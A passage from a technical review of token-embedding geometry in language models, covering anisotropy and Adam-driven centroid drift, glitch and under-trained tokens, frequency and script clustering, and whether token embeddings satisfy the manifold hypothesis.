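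Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the explanation by removing the imbalance. Their variant, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, so every embedding has the same effective learning rate. The rest of the network uses ordinary Adam. They trained pairs of models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, differing only in whether the embeddings used ordinary or Coupled Adam. The table gives some results, with the centroid's distance from the origin as a fraction of the average embedding length.

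| Parameters | Training tokens | Centroid, Adam | Centroid, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
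| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The intervention changes only one thing and removes most of the offset, which is strong evidence that Adam's per-token scaling causes most of the drift in these models. Using plain gradient descent for the embeddings alone also had the predicted effect. In the 125-million-parameter model, it kept the centroid at 0.01 to 0.02 of a token's length, although the embeddings needed a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher than usual.

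The centroid still moved somewhat under Coupled Adam, and its offset reached 0.14 at 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The derivation covers only the gradient from a vector's use as an output. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying accounts for the remaining movement, because a tied vector also receives a gradient from its use as an input, but they did not test this.

### What happens to a separate input matrix

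In an untied model such as GPT-J, the output gradient changes $U$ but not $E$. An input row $x_i$ affects the loss, and so receives a gradient back through all the layers, only when token $i$ occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its row stays at its random starting point, apart from any weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step.

Input gradients need not sum to zero across the vocabulary, because shifting every input embedding by the same vector changes what the first layer receives and can change the loss. Even plain gradient descent could therefore move the centroid of $E$, and equalising Adam's step sizes wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

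Neither the argument about rare tokens nor the one about Adam explains the strong shared direction in GPT-J's input embeddings. A constant component in every input may work as a bias term for the early layers, so that training would move all the common tokens towards it. This is a conjecture, and the Coupled Adam experiments don't provide evidence for or against it.

### Self-attention and hidden states

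Byte-level models can be used to test the rare-token explanation because their vocabularies have only a few hundred symbols, with no long tail of rare words. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran Wikipedia text through several models that read characters or bytes and averaged the cosine similarity between hidden states at each layer. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Models that both read and predicted characters or bytes, such as ByT5 and CANINE-c, tended to be more anisotropic than those that predicted words or word pieces.

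They then tested speech and image models. Every layer of three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) had an average cosine of at least 0.2. The results for image transformers were less uniform. ViT had low values throughout, and MiT had isotropic hidden states. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested, which use local filters instead of attention, were also isotropic.

Godey and colleagues looked for a mechanism by taking a single untrained transformer layer, set up like one of BERT's, and adding the same random vector to all its inputs. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were, however long the added vector was. Longer vectors also made attention sharper, meaning that each position put more of its weight on a few others.

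Godey and colleagues also tracked the queries and keys in BERT's attention heads during training. An attention head computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for each position, and position $i$ attends most to positions $j$ where $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large. Over training, the average query $\bar{q}$ and the average key $\bar{k}$ drifted in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention grew sharper. They proposed that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps to produce it by making the inner products larger.

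Part of that link fails for an algebraic reason. Write $q_i = \bar{q} + a_i$ and $k_j = \bar{k} + b_j$. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot b_j + a_i \cdot b_j$$

For a given query, $q_i \cdot \bar{k}$ is the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels it. The average key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, and a large $\bar{q} \cdot \bar{k}$ can't sharpen them. The mechanism can still work through the average query, because a longer $\bar{q}$ can sharpen attention through $\bar{q} \cdot b_j$, which makes every position favour the same few others.

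Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy. They also tested whether the average cosine at each layer rises with the length of the mean hidden state, as it should if drift is responsible. It did in most models that use word-piece tokens, but not in HuBERT or in one version of Whisper. For images, they reported that the two were generally correlated in transformers but not in convolutional networks. An earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the image results. The image results are weak evidence because each correlation covers only a dozen or so layers per model.

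### Is anisotropy inherent?

Machina and Mercer replied in 2024 with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexamples are the large models in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that these models are more isotropic than comparable ones, and that Machina and Mercer attribute the difference to Pythia's separate input and output matrices.

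Both sides measured hidden states, but in different models. Godey and colleagues mainly studied BERT-like models, character and byte models, and models for speech and images, while Machina and Mercer studied large text generators without tying. If "inherent" means that every transformer must have anisotropic hidden states, the large Pythia models are evidence against the claim, and so is MiT, which Godey and colleagues tested themselves. The weaker claim still holds that transformers often develop anisotropy without a long-tailed vocabulary. Godey and colleagues' conclusion that anisotropy affects transformers "almost systematically" fits their evidence better than their paper's title does.

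None of this settles anything about input embeddings, where tying makes a shared direction more likely but, as GPT-J shows, isn't required for one.

### Frequency, movement and the directions of the gradient

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied anisotropy by tracking how token embeddings moved during training. They used the embedding matrices that several models' developers had saved during training, leaving out the earliest, and measured each token's typical distance from its mean position over time. In four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5, so frequent tokens tended to move less. The correlation was weak in the smaller EuroBERT model, at about −0.2, and slightly positive in the larger one, at about 0.1.

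Bernas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exception. EuroBERT learned by filling in masked words, with half of the text hidden, and its developers balanced the training data across languages.

A correlation of −0.5 means that frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in movement. The pattern fits the idea that Adam gives rare tokens larger steps. But the measure doesn't distinguish a token that jitters around a settled position, which is how Bernas and colleagues interpret the movement, from one that is still moving steadily in one direction. It also doesn't show whether the rare tokens move together, as they must to shift the centroid.

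One theory of anisotropy assumes that hidden states lie, at least locally, near a smooth curved surface. A small step of length $t$ along this surface departs from the tangent plane by only about $t^2$. Because the gradient of a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, its component perpendicular to the surface is only about $t$ times as large as its component along it. Training would then strengthen the tangent directions, later layers would come to depend on them, and the imbalance would reinforce itself.

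The tangent plane isn't directly observable, so Bernas and colleagues approximated it. For each of ten models, they collected hidden states from the first 30% of training around chosen tokens and used PCA to find the few directions in which these varied most. They then computed the gradient matrix

$$B = \sum_j g_j\,(x_j - \mu)^\top$$

where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$, $\mu$ is the mean of the early hidden states and $g_j$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The gradient energy in a set of directions is the sum of the squared entries of $B$ projected onto them, divided by the number of directions.

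The energy was usually much higher in the PCA directions than in an equal number of directions perpendicular to them. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT model, it was 21 times as high early in training and 2.3 times as high in the last 30%. The ratio generally fell during training, but in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT, a French model, it rose from 66 to 337. Removing the PCA directions also generally made the gradients more isotropic than removing the perpendicular ones, especially early on.

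The energy test is easier to pass than these ratios suggest, because $x_j - \mu$ is a factor in $B$. $B$ must be small in directions where the inputs hardly vary, and the method selects the directions where they vary most for one side of the comparison. A high ratio is therefore almost guaranteed unless the output gradients counteract it. The finding is consistent with a self-reinforcing process but doesn't show that one occurs. Because the method subtracts $\mu$ first, the finding concerns the spread around the mean and can't explain the distance of GPT-J's centroid from the origin.

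The table sets out where each proposed cause can act directly.

| Proposed cause | Tied input embeddings | Untied input embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss pushes rare tokens away from hidden states | Yes | No | No |
| Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens | Yes, the centroid moves | Possible, but the cancellation argument doesn't apply | No |
| Self-attention favours shared components | No | No | Yes |
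| Gradients follow the tangent directions | Only the spread around the mean | Only the spread around the mean | Only the spread around the mean |

Parts of the network can affect each other indirectly across any of these boundaries, because they are all trained together. For instance, if attention works better when its input has a constant component, the gradients passed back through it could add that component to the embeddings.

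### Does anisotropy do harm?

A component shared by all the output embeddings cannot change a prediction, because it adds the same amount to every token's score. A component shared by all the input embeddings does reach the first layer, but the layer's weights can learn to allow for it because it is the same for every token.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested raw cosine as a measure of word similarity by correlating the cosines between embeddings with human ratings. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.05 with Adam and 0.57 with Coupled Adam. In the largest model, it was 0.54 with Adam and 0.67 with Coupled Adam. Centring Adam's embeddings after training might recover some of that gain, much as Rajaee and Pilehvar's corrections improved sentence comparisons without retraining.

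In early work, Gao and colleagues also reported better predictions after adding a penalty to the training loss proportional to the average cosine between embeddings. By the identity that links the average cosine to the mean embedding, this amounts to scaling every embedding to length 1 and penalising the squared length of their mean. The penalty lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 2.0 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and improved translation by about one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that embeddings can still degenerate under this penalty.

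*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes the degenerate text that language models can produce to anisotropy. Its proposed remedy substantially reduced the problem on three benchmarks in two languages. But the remedy combines a new training objective with a new way of choosing each next token, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much of it came from changing the geometry.

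Smoothing the training targets weakens the push on rare tokens. If the target gives token $i$ a share $t_i$ instead of 0 or 1, the gradient becomes $(p_i - t_i)h$, and even a token that is never correct moves towards $h$ whenever the model gives it a probability below $t_i$. In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) gave part of the target to words with grammatical roles similar to the correct word's. In a small eight-layer RoBERTa model trained on about 10 million tokens, this lowered the average cosine between hidden states from 0.51 to between 0.31 and 0.40, depending on the variant.

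The variant with the lowest anisotropy did slightly better than the unsmoothed model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (72.2% against 71.4%) and at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (83.7 against 82.9). It did worse on the other three tasks, with the largest drop on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (67.7 against 69.6). Smoothing also reduced the model's tendency to prefer ungrammatical sentences made of common words. Anisotropy and this bias fell together (correlation 0.73), but smoothing acts on both, so the correlation doesn't show that either causes the other.

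Some researchers have found anisotropy useful. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff controlled the degree of isotropy during training. According to Bernas and colleagues' summary, preserving or increasing anisotropy improved performance on later tasks in many settings. Rudman and Eickhoff's measure, IsoScore*, ignores the offset, as IsoScore does, so their results don't show whether the offset itself helps. Diehl Martinez and colleagues cite a study by Ait-Saada and Nadif in which higher anisotropy seemed to help with grouping texts by meaning. They also cite one by Ding and colleagues in which reducing anisotropy did not consistently improve language understanding.

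The Coupled Adam experiments test most directly whether the offset in token embeddings is harmful, because they remove most of the offset during training and measure the loss. The smallest model clearly benefited. After 20 billion tokens, its perplexity was about 19.5 with Coupled Adam and 20.7 without it. The two larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when trained on the smaller amount of text, and almost the same when trained on four times as much. At 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, cutting the offset from 41% to 14% of a token embedding's length lowered the loss by 0.002, in a single pair of training runs. If the offset harms prediction at that scale, the harm is too small for this experiment to establish.

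## Why do unused, rare and some non-Latin tokens sit in groups of their own?

Training treats all the tokens it never uses alike, so their embeddings stay bunched together while the rest of the vocabulary spreads out. Tokens that training used only a few times can form another group elsewhere. Tokens of one writing system often lie together as well, and it is less clear how much of this comes from the script itself and how much from the tokens' rarity. Four populations are involved:

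- padding entries, which no text ever produces
- leftover strings, which were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare or absent in the training text
- byte fragments, which hold only part of a character
- rare-script tokens, which are ordinary words and characters from writing systems that the training text under-represents

### How unused entries get into a vocabulary

Developers add padding entries on purpose. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, explain that GPT-J's 143 spare rows give its embedding matrix a more easily divisible size. Other developers reserve entries so users can fine-tune the model without changing the tokenizer.

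Unused and rare tokens come from the way most tokenizers choose their vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers run this procedure on a smaller dataset than the model's training text. If the two differ, a string can be common enough in the sample to get a token but hardly occur in training.

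A single file in the tokenizer's training data can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a coding model with published tokenizer data, to one document about long variable names in Java, and others to one list of Wordle solutions. Merging also leaves intermediate tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username " TheNitromeFan" and also " TheNitrome", a step towards building it. Wherever the text continues with "Fan", the tokenizer outputs only the longer token.

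Byte fragments arise in the same way. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses one byte for each basic Latin character and two to four for every other character. To build a three-byte Chinese character, byte-pair encoding first merges two of the bytes, and the resulting fragment has little use once the whole character has a token. Tokens for 13 of the 256 single-byte values have no use because those bytes never occur in valid UTF-8.

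Rare-script tokens are complete and readable, and may occasionally appear in the training text. They become rare when developers reuse a multilingual tokenizer for a model trained on a narrower range of text. For example, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the company's open models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, with 201,088 tokens, but their training text focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

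### The discovery of the glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found the problem while developing a gradient-based search for prompts. They wanted to know whether related tokens lie close together, so they ran k-means clustering on the token embeddings. K-means picks $k$ starting points, assigns each token to the nearest point, moves each point to the mean of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Many of the clusters made sense. To check what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its mean.

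Over many runs, the same few tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They had no visible connection with the clusters and rarely belonged to the cluster whose mean they were nearest to. Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of these tokens were among the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, not the closest to the origin, as the two had first guessed.

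In GPT-J, the token closest to the centroid is " attRot", at a distance of 0.0618, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is fifth at 0.0628. The average token is 1.003 away. The closest 28 tokens all lie within 0.0643 of the centroid, so no two of them are more than 0.13 apart, whereas two ordinary tokens are about 1.42 apart.

Thirteen of those 28 tokens print only as a replacement symbol. Their positions in the vocabulary (124, 125 and 177 to 187) show that they are the 13 bytes that valid UTF-8 never contains. Properly encoded training text cannot have included them, so they serve as a control group. The usernames and code fragments at the same distance were probably almost absent from GPT-J's training text too.

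The tokens also caused strange behaviour. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand suspect tokens in lists of 50. This left 374 problem tokens. They considered 241 merely confusing, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty", and about 133 truly weird, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which it repeated as "distribute".

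A token's distance from the centroid doesn't reliably indicate whether it behaves oddly. mwatkins later reported that some glitch tokens lie unusually far from GPT-J's centroid rather than close to it. The token " petertodd", which drew some of the oddest replies from GPT-3, is the 74th closest token to the centroid in GPT-J but lies at an ordinary distance in two GPT-2 models. The behavioural tests also used GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose embeddings OpenAI has not published, so we can't infer from GPT-J's distances where the tokens sit in those models.

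### Why a token near the centroid is nearest to so many clusters

Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively put the puzzle down to the nature of 768-dimensional space, but a short calculation explains it. Measure every position from the centroid, so that token $i$ becomes its remainder $r_i$, with a length of about 1. A cluster of $n$ tokens has its mean at $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$, which lies at some distance $R$ from the centroid. The average squared distance between the members and their mean is

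$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|r_i - m\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|r_i\|^2 - \|m\|^2 \approx 1 - R^2$$

A typical member therefore lies $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ from the cluster's mean. A token at the centroid lies $R$ from it, so it is closer than a typical member when

$$R < \sqrt{1-R^2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad R < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The value of $R$ depends on how similar the members are. If the average cosine between two different members' remainders is $s$, then

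$$R^2 \approx s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

For a cluster of 50 tokens with $s = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.46. A typical member lies 0.89 from the mean, but a glitch token lies about 0.47 from it. In a large cluster, an ordinary token can be nearest to the mean only if the members are very similar (an average cosine above about 0.5) or one of them lies unusually close to the mean.

One glitch token can be the nearest token to hundreds of cluster means, but k-means assigns it only to the cluster whose mean is closest to it. This is why Rumbelow and Watkins rarely found glitch tokens in the clusters they seemed to represent.

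The same reasoning applies to vectors that aren't cluster means. A vector at distance $R$ from GPT-J's centroid in a random direction lies about $\sqrt{R^2+1}$ from an ordinary token and about $R$ from a glitch token. The glitch token is therefore nearest unless the vector is several units from the centroid, where a small difference in direction can outweigh the gap between these two distances. When the nearest token to a vector in GPT-J is a glitch token, the vector may simply resemble no token in particular.

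McCormick (2025) had a related problem when comparing vectors with GPT-2's vocabulary. The closest matches were often very rare or very common tokens, so McCormick filtered out both. The likely cause in this case was GPT-2's built-in bias for or against predicting each token, which is strongest for the rarest and most common tokens.

### Where training leaves an unused row

Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why unused tokens should lie near the centroid. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in an open recreation of GPT-2's training text. He offered an explanation based on weight tying.

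Training changes an unseen token's embedding only through its output role, so its input embedding also changes in a tied model like GPT-2, but not in an untied one. Nanda therefore thought that the clustering results were an artefact of GPT-2's tying and would not carry over to GPT-3, which he believed to be untied. But another commenter pointed out that glitch tokens still lie near the centroid in GPT-J, which is untied and uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

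GPT-J's distances also contradict the simplest account of an untied model, in which unused rows stay at random starting points around the origin. Such rows would be nearly perpendicular to the centroid, not within 0.07 of it. GPT-J's unused rows must have acquired the same large component as the other rows, even though no text used them. Training each common token's row towards a shared direction would not have moved the unused rows.

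An input layer with a learned bias would produce this pattern. Suppose the layer adds one vector $b$ to every token's own vector $w_i$, so that the published row is

$$x_i = b + w_i$$

Each position in the training text then updates $b$, whichever token is there. An unused token with a small $w_i$ ends up close to $b$, and so does the centroid if the other $w_i$ mostly cancel. A commenter on the glitch-token post pointed to a bias parameter of this kind. It would explain why GPT-J's centroid is so distant even without tying, although the distances alone don't prove it.

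Two sheets of statistics, *Pythia-1b-deduped* and *OpenLLaMa-3b*, give the same measurements for two other open models.

| Model | Centroid to origin | Average token to centroid | Closest token to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.718 | 1.003 | 0.062 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.053 | 1.052 | 0.108 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.185 | 1.253 | 0.185 |

In OpenLLaMA, the ten tokens closest to the centroid are between 0.1849 and 0.1853 away from it. This is almost exactly the centroid's distance from the origin, as expected if the tokens' embedding rows were practically zero. All ten are single characters, such as "O", "s" and "!", but they appear to be spare byte tokens rather than the ordinary tokens for these common characters, because each token's number is 3 higher than its character's byte value. Land and Bartolo found that many tokenizers, including Llama 2's, have a token for every byte as well as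 ordinary tokens for the same characters, so the tokenizer never outputs the spares.

The ten tokens closest to the centroid of Pythia's embeddings are all whitespace or control characters. The centroid lies near the origin, so any embedding row with a small norm is also close to the centroid.

How short an unused row becomes depends on weight decay. Land and Bartolo compared two versions of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. The first version applied no weight decay to embeddings, and row length did not indicate which tokens were unused. Version 1.7 did apply it, and the rows of unused tokens shrank almost to zero. Pythia's training code shrinks only the weights used in the current step, so its unused rows are short but not zero. The location of unused tokens therefore depends on the starting values, the weight decay and any shared bias. In these three models, it happens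 to be near the centroid.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo used these regularities to find under-trained tokens without access to the training text. For untied models, they ranked tokens by the length of their input rows, shortest first. This works even for GPT-J, where the 28 tokens closest to the centroid have lengths between 1.74 and 1.78, compared with about 2 for a typical token.

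For tied models, they start from entries known to be unused, such as reserved tokens. They average the output rows of these entries to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$ and rank every token by its cosine distance from it, $1 - \cos(u_i, u_{\text{ref}})$. They then test the closest 2% with repetitive prompts, which make the model output the tested token with high probability if the token is normal. If the token's probability stays below 1% on all the prompts, they count it as confirmed.

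They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, using counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through its training text. The rankings tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. Testing only the top-ranked 2% of tokens confirmed 175 of the 191 found by testing the entire vocabulary.

| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 999 | 67 |
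| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training text | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's cl100k | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's cl100k | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer are the most informative because the token strings are nearly the same. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, and OLMo has 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX. Both differences fit the idea that a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the training text leaves tokens untrained. But the counts also depend on the model. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had only 800, although the same number were tested in each.

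The test can also miss tokens that cause trouble in use. It excludes byte fragments and entries the tokenizer can never produce, because these don't fit into the prompts. The confirmed tokens are therefore mostly leftover strings, with some rare-script tokens.

### From unused to merely rare

Embeddings vary gradually with token frequency, in addition to the gap between unused and common tokens. In 18 open language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and in two small models trained on Shakespeare, one direction in the embeddings tracks the logarithm of token frequency, typically with a correlation of about 0.9. Researchers find this direction by rotating the embeddings onto their principal components, keeping those significantly related to log frequency, and fitting a weighted sum of them.

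A fit with thousands of components would produce a correlation of about $\sqrt{d/N}$ on pure noise, or 0.29 with GPT-J's dimensions and vocabulary, so 0.9 is a real effect. In untied models, the direction appears in both the embedding and unembedding matrices. The tokens that score as rarest on it match the known glitch tokens well.

GPT-2 seems to have both a continuous direction and a separate group, though the first doesn't imply the second. The blog post *GPT2 is unigram-ist* includes a PCA plot in which the rarest tokens clump together. It also describes optimising a single final hidden state in GPT-2 Medium to make the model's output probabilities match the overall token frequencies. The match was good for most tokens, but the probabilities of the rarest were too high, as if the matrix grouped together all tokens below a certain frequency. That cutoff is uncertain because the frequencies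 came from a sample of 2,000 documents, with an artificial minimum for tokens that didn't appear.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked the embeddings across 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups and compared the distances between words at each stage with those at the end of training. Only the 100 most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. Rarer words moved further each time they occurred, but they didn't occur often enough to erase it. Words of similar frequency rank also moved closer together throughout training.

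Random starting positions contain no clusters, so incomplete training alone doesn't group rare tokens. They look like a group if they start near one point and the common tokens move away, or if something later moves them all in the same direction.

The gpt-oss models have one group of mostly unused tokens and another of rare ones. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, plotted the lengths of the models' input embeddings and found about 936 tokens with embedding lengths near 2, far shorter than the rest. These are mainly reserved entries and bytes that valid UTF-8 doesn't use. Many rare tokens in Chinese, Abkhaz, Thai and other languages have embeddings that are longer than normal, far from the mean and unusually similar to one another. Several of the Chinese tokens are phrases from gambling and adult websites.

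Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate the 50 longest Chinese tokens and name their language, to test whether the models had seen such strings. The models recognised some and failed on many others. A token that a model can translate must have occurred in its training text, so at least some of these tokens are rare rather than unused. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub also tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448.

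Finke did not explain why rare tokens have longer embeddings than common ones. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens might lengthen their embeddings, but this wouldn't explain why those embeddings point in similar directions. A commenter on the post warned that length may also reflect several influences.

### Script or frequency?

Embedding spaces can separate tokens by writing system. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) studied the input embeddings of XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL, two multilingual models of similar size. They sorted tokens by script, with further categories for numbers, punctuation and symbols, and trained a linear classifier to recognise each category. On balanced samples, where guessing would give 50%, the average accuracy was 99.2% for XLM-R and 93.3% for mT5.

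But scripts can be linearly separable without forming separate clusters. Wen-Yi and Mimno found that a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from an average of 1.64 script categories in XLM-R and 7.61 in mT5, where the neighbours were often translations. A token's script can be identified from its mT5 embedding, but meaning has more influence than script on which tokens are close together.

Wen-Yi and Mimno found no evidence that more frequent tokens had a wider mix of scripts among their neighbours. This counts against frequency as a simple explanation for the mixing, but it doesn't show whether rare tokens lie apart from most other tokens. The two models differ in architecture, training method and training text, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

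Comparing tokens within one script makes the role of frequency clearer. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three models. In GPT-OSS-120B, two of the strongest directions pick out simplified and traditional Chinese characters. Chinese lottery and gambling phrases, however, score almost as low as the reserved entries on a measure of how strongly each token's row contributes to the decomposition. Script can't explain the difference, since both groups are Chinese. Frequency is a more likely cause, although the phrases also differ from single characters in length and subject.

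Miyashita's measure depends mostly on length. With the output matrix written as $U = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,|P_{ik}| = \sum_k |u_i \cdot q_k|$$

which is the sum of the absolute coordinates of row $u_i$ after a rotation. A short row therefore scores low whatever its direction. Miyashita suggests that the lowest-scoring tokens all point in the same "garbage" direction, but equal scores indicate only that the rows are about equally short.

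In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many tokens score almost exactly the minimum (3.01, against an average of 29.2). They include Hebrew sequences, Arabic diacritics and the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". Since these words are very common in Thai, training must have used their tokens very little. The training text may have contained little Thai, or the tokenizer may split Thai in a way that never produces these tokens, in which case they are unused entries that happen to be Thai. By contrast, Korean characters in the same model form a tight group without showing the signs of under-training. They dominate several strong directions, and the leading tokens on these directions have average cosines above 0.6.

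To separate the effects of script and frequency, researchers would need to compare tokens from different scripts that were equally common in the training text, and tokens from the same script that differed in frequency. None of these studies did both. Papadimitriou and Prince used only English words and couldn't separate frequency from grammatical function. Miyashita and Finke had no counts from the training text. Land and Bartolo had these counts for OLMo, but used them to validate their detection method, not to compare scripts.

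## What does it mean for an input to be off the manifold?

An input is "off the manifold" if it lies away from the surface that real tokens supposedly lie on or near. Researchers disagree about whether token embeddings lie near a smooth surface. In practice, the phrase has to refer to some measurement, such as distance to the nearest token, and a vector can be off the manifold by one measurement but not by another.

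### Surfaces, points and dimension

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close enough. The Earth's surface, for example, curves through three dimensions, but two numbers, latitude and longitude, fix a position on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. An aircraft in flight is off this manifold by its altitude. A figure eight is not a manifold because its crossing point, called a singularity, looks like an X at any magnification, while every other point looks like part of a line.

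The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data in a high-dimensional space lie near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. For GPT-J, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, it would mean that far fewer than 4,096 numbers are enough to specify a token's position.

Calling an input off-manifold requires a model of what lies between the token embeddings, because the embeddings alone don't determine a manifold. GPT-J's 50,257 token embeddings are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and infinitely many surfaces pass through all of them. Almost every other vector is off the manifold if we take it to be a single curve through these points, but none is if we take it to be the whole space.

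The estimated dimension depends on how many points the estimator is given. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) applied a standard estimator to random subsets of one small Pythia model's vocabulary. The median estimate fell from 161 with 1,000 tokens to 28 with 16,000, and the full vocabulary gave 14.

### Counting neighbours

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $n$ dimensions, volume grows as $r^n$. If tokens are spread evenly over an $n$-dimensional surface, the number $N(r)$ of tokens within distance $r$ of a given token grows in the same way, so

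$$\log N(r) \approx n \log r + \text{constant}$$

The slope of this line is the estimated dimension near that token.

Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, estimated the dimension around every token in GPT-2 and in Llemma 7B, a model specialised in mathematics. For each token, they sorted the distances to all the others and fitted a line to $\log k$ against the logarithm of the $k$th distance, which is the radius of a ball holding $k$ tokens. The slope of the line estimates the dimension. GPT-2's median slope was 15.8 for the 1,694 tokens that represent numbers and 498 for the rest. Llemma's medians were 6.84 and 10.5. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so Dey and colleagues concluded that the tokens lie on a stratified manifold, which is made up of pieces with different dimensions.

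They also suggested that GPT-2 is bad at mathematics partly because its number tokens share one piece. Their comparison with Llemma is weak evidence for this, because Llemma has about 56 times as many parameters and its developers optimised it for mathematics.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned the neighbour count into a statistical test with three null hypotheses. One is that the tokens around a given token lie on a manifold of limited curvature, so that the slope stays constant as the ball grows. The other two, for smaller and larger radii, allow a more general structure called a fibre bundle, such as a long ribbon. The area of ribbon inside a small disc grows as $r^2$, but once the disc is wider than the ribbon, that area grows only as $r$. The slope of a fibre bundle can fall in this way as the radius grows, but it can't rise.

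A significant change of slope at a token rejects the manifold hypothesis there, and a significant rise also rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis. The significance level was 0.001. The table gives the counts from the paper's preprint and adds two calculated columns. The strict threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | 0.1% of tokens | Fibre bundle rejections (smaller, larger radius) | Manifold p-values below strict threshold |
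|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12, 7 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0, 1 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0, 0 | 1 |

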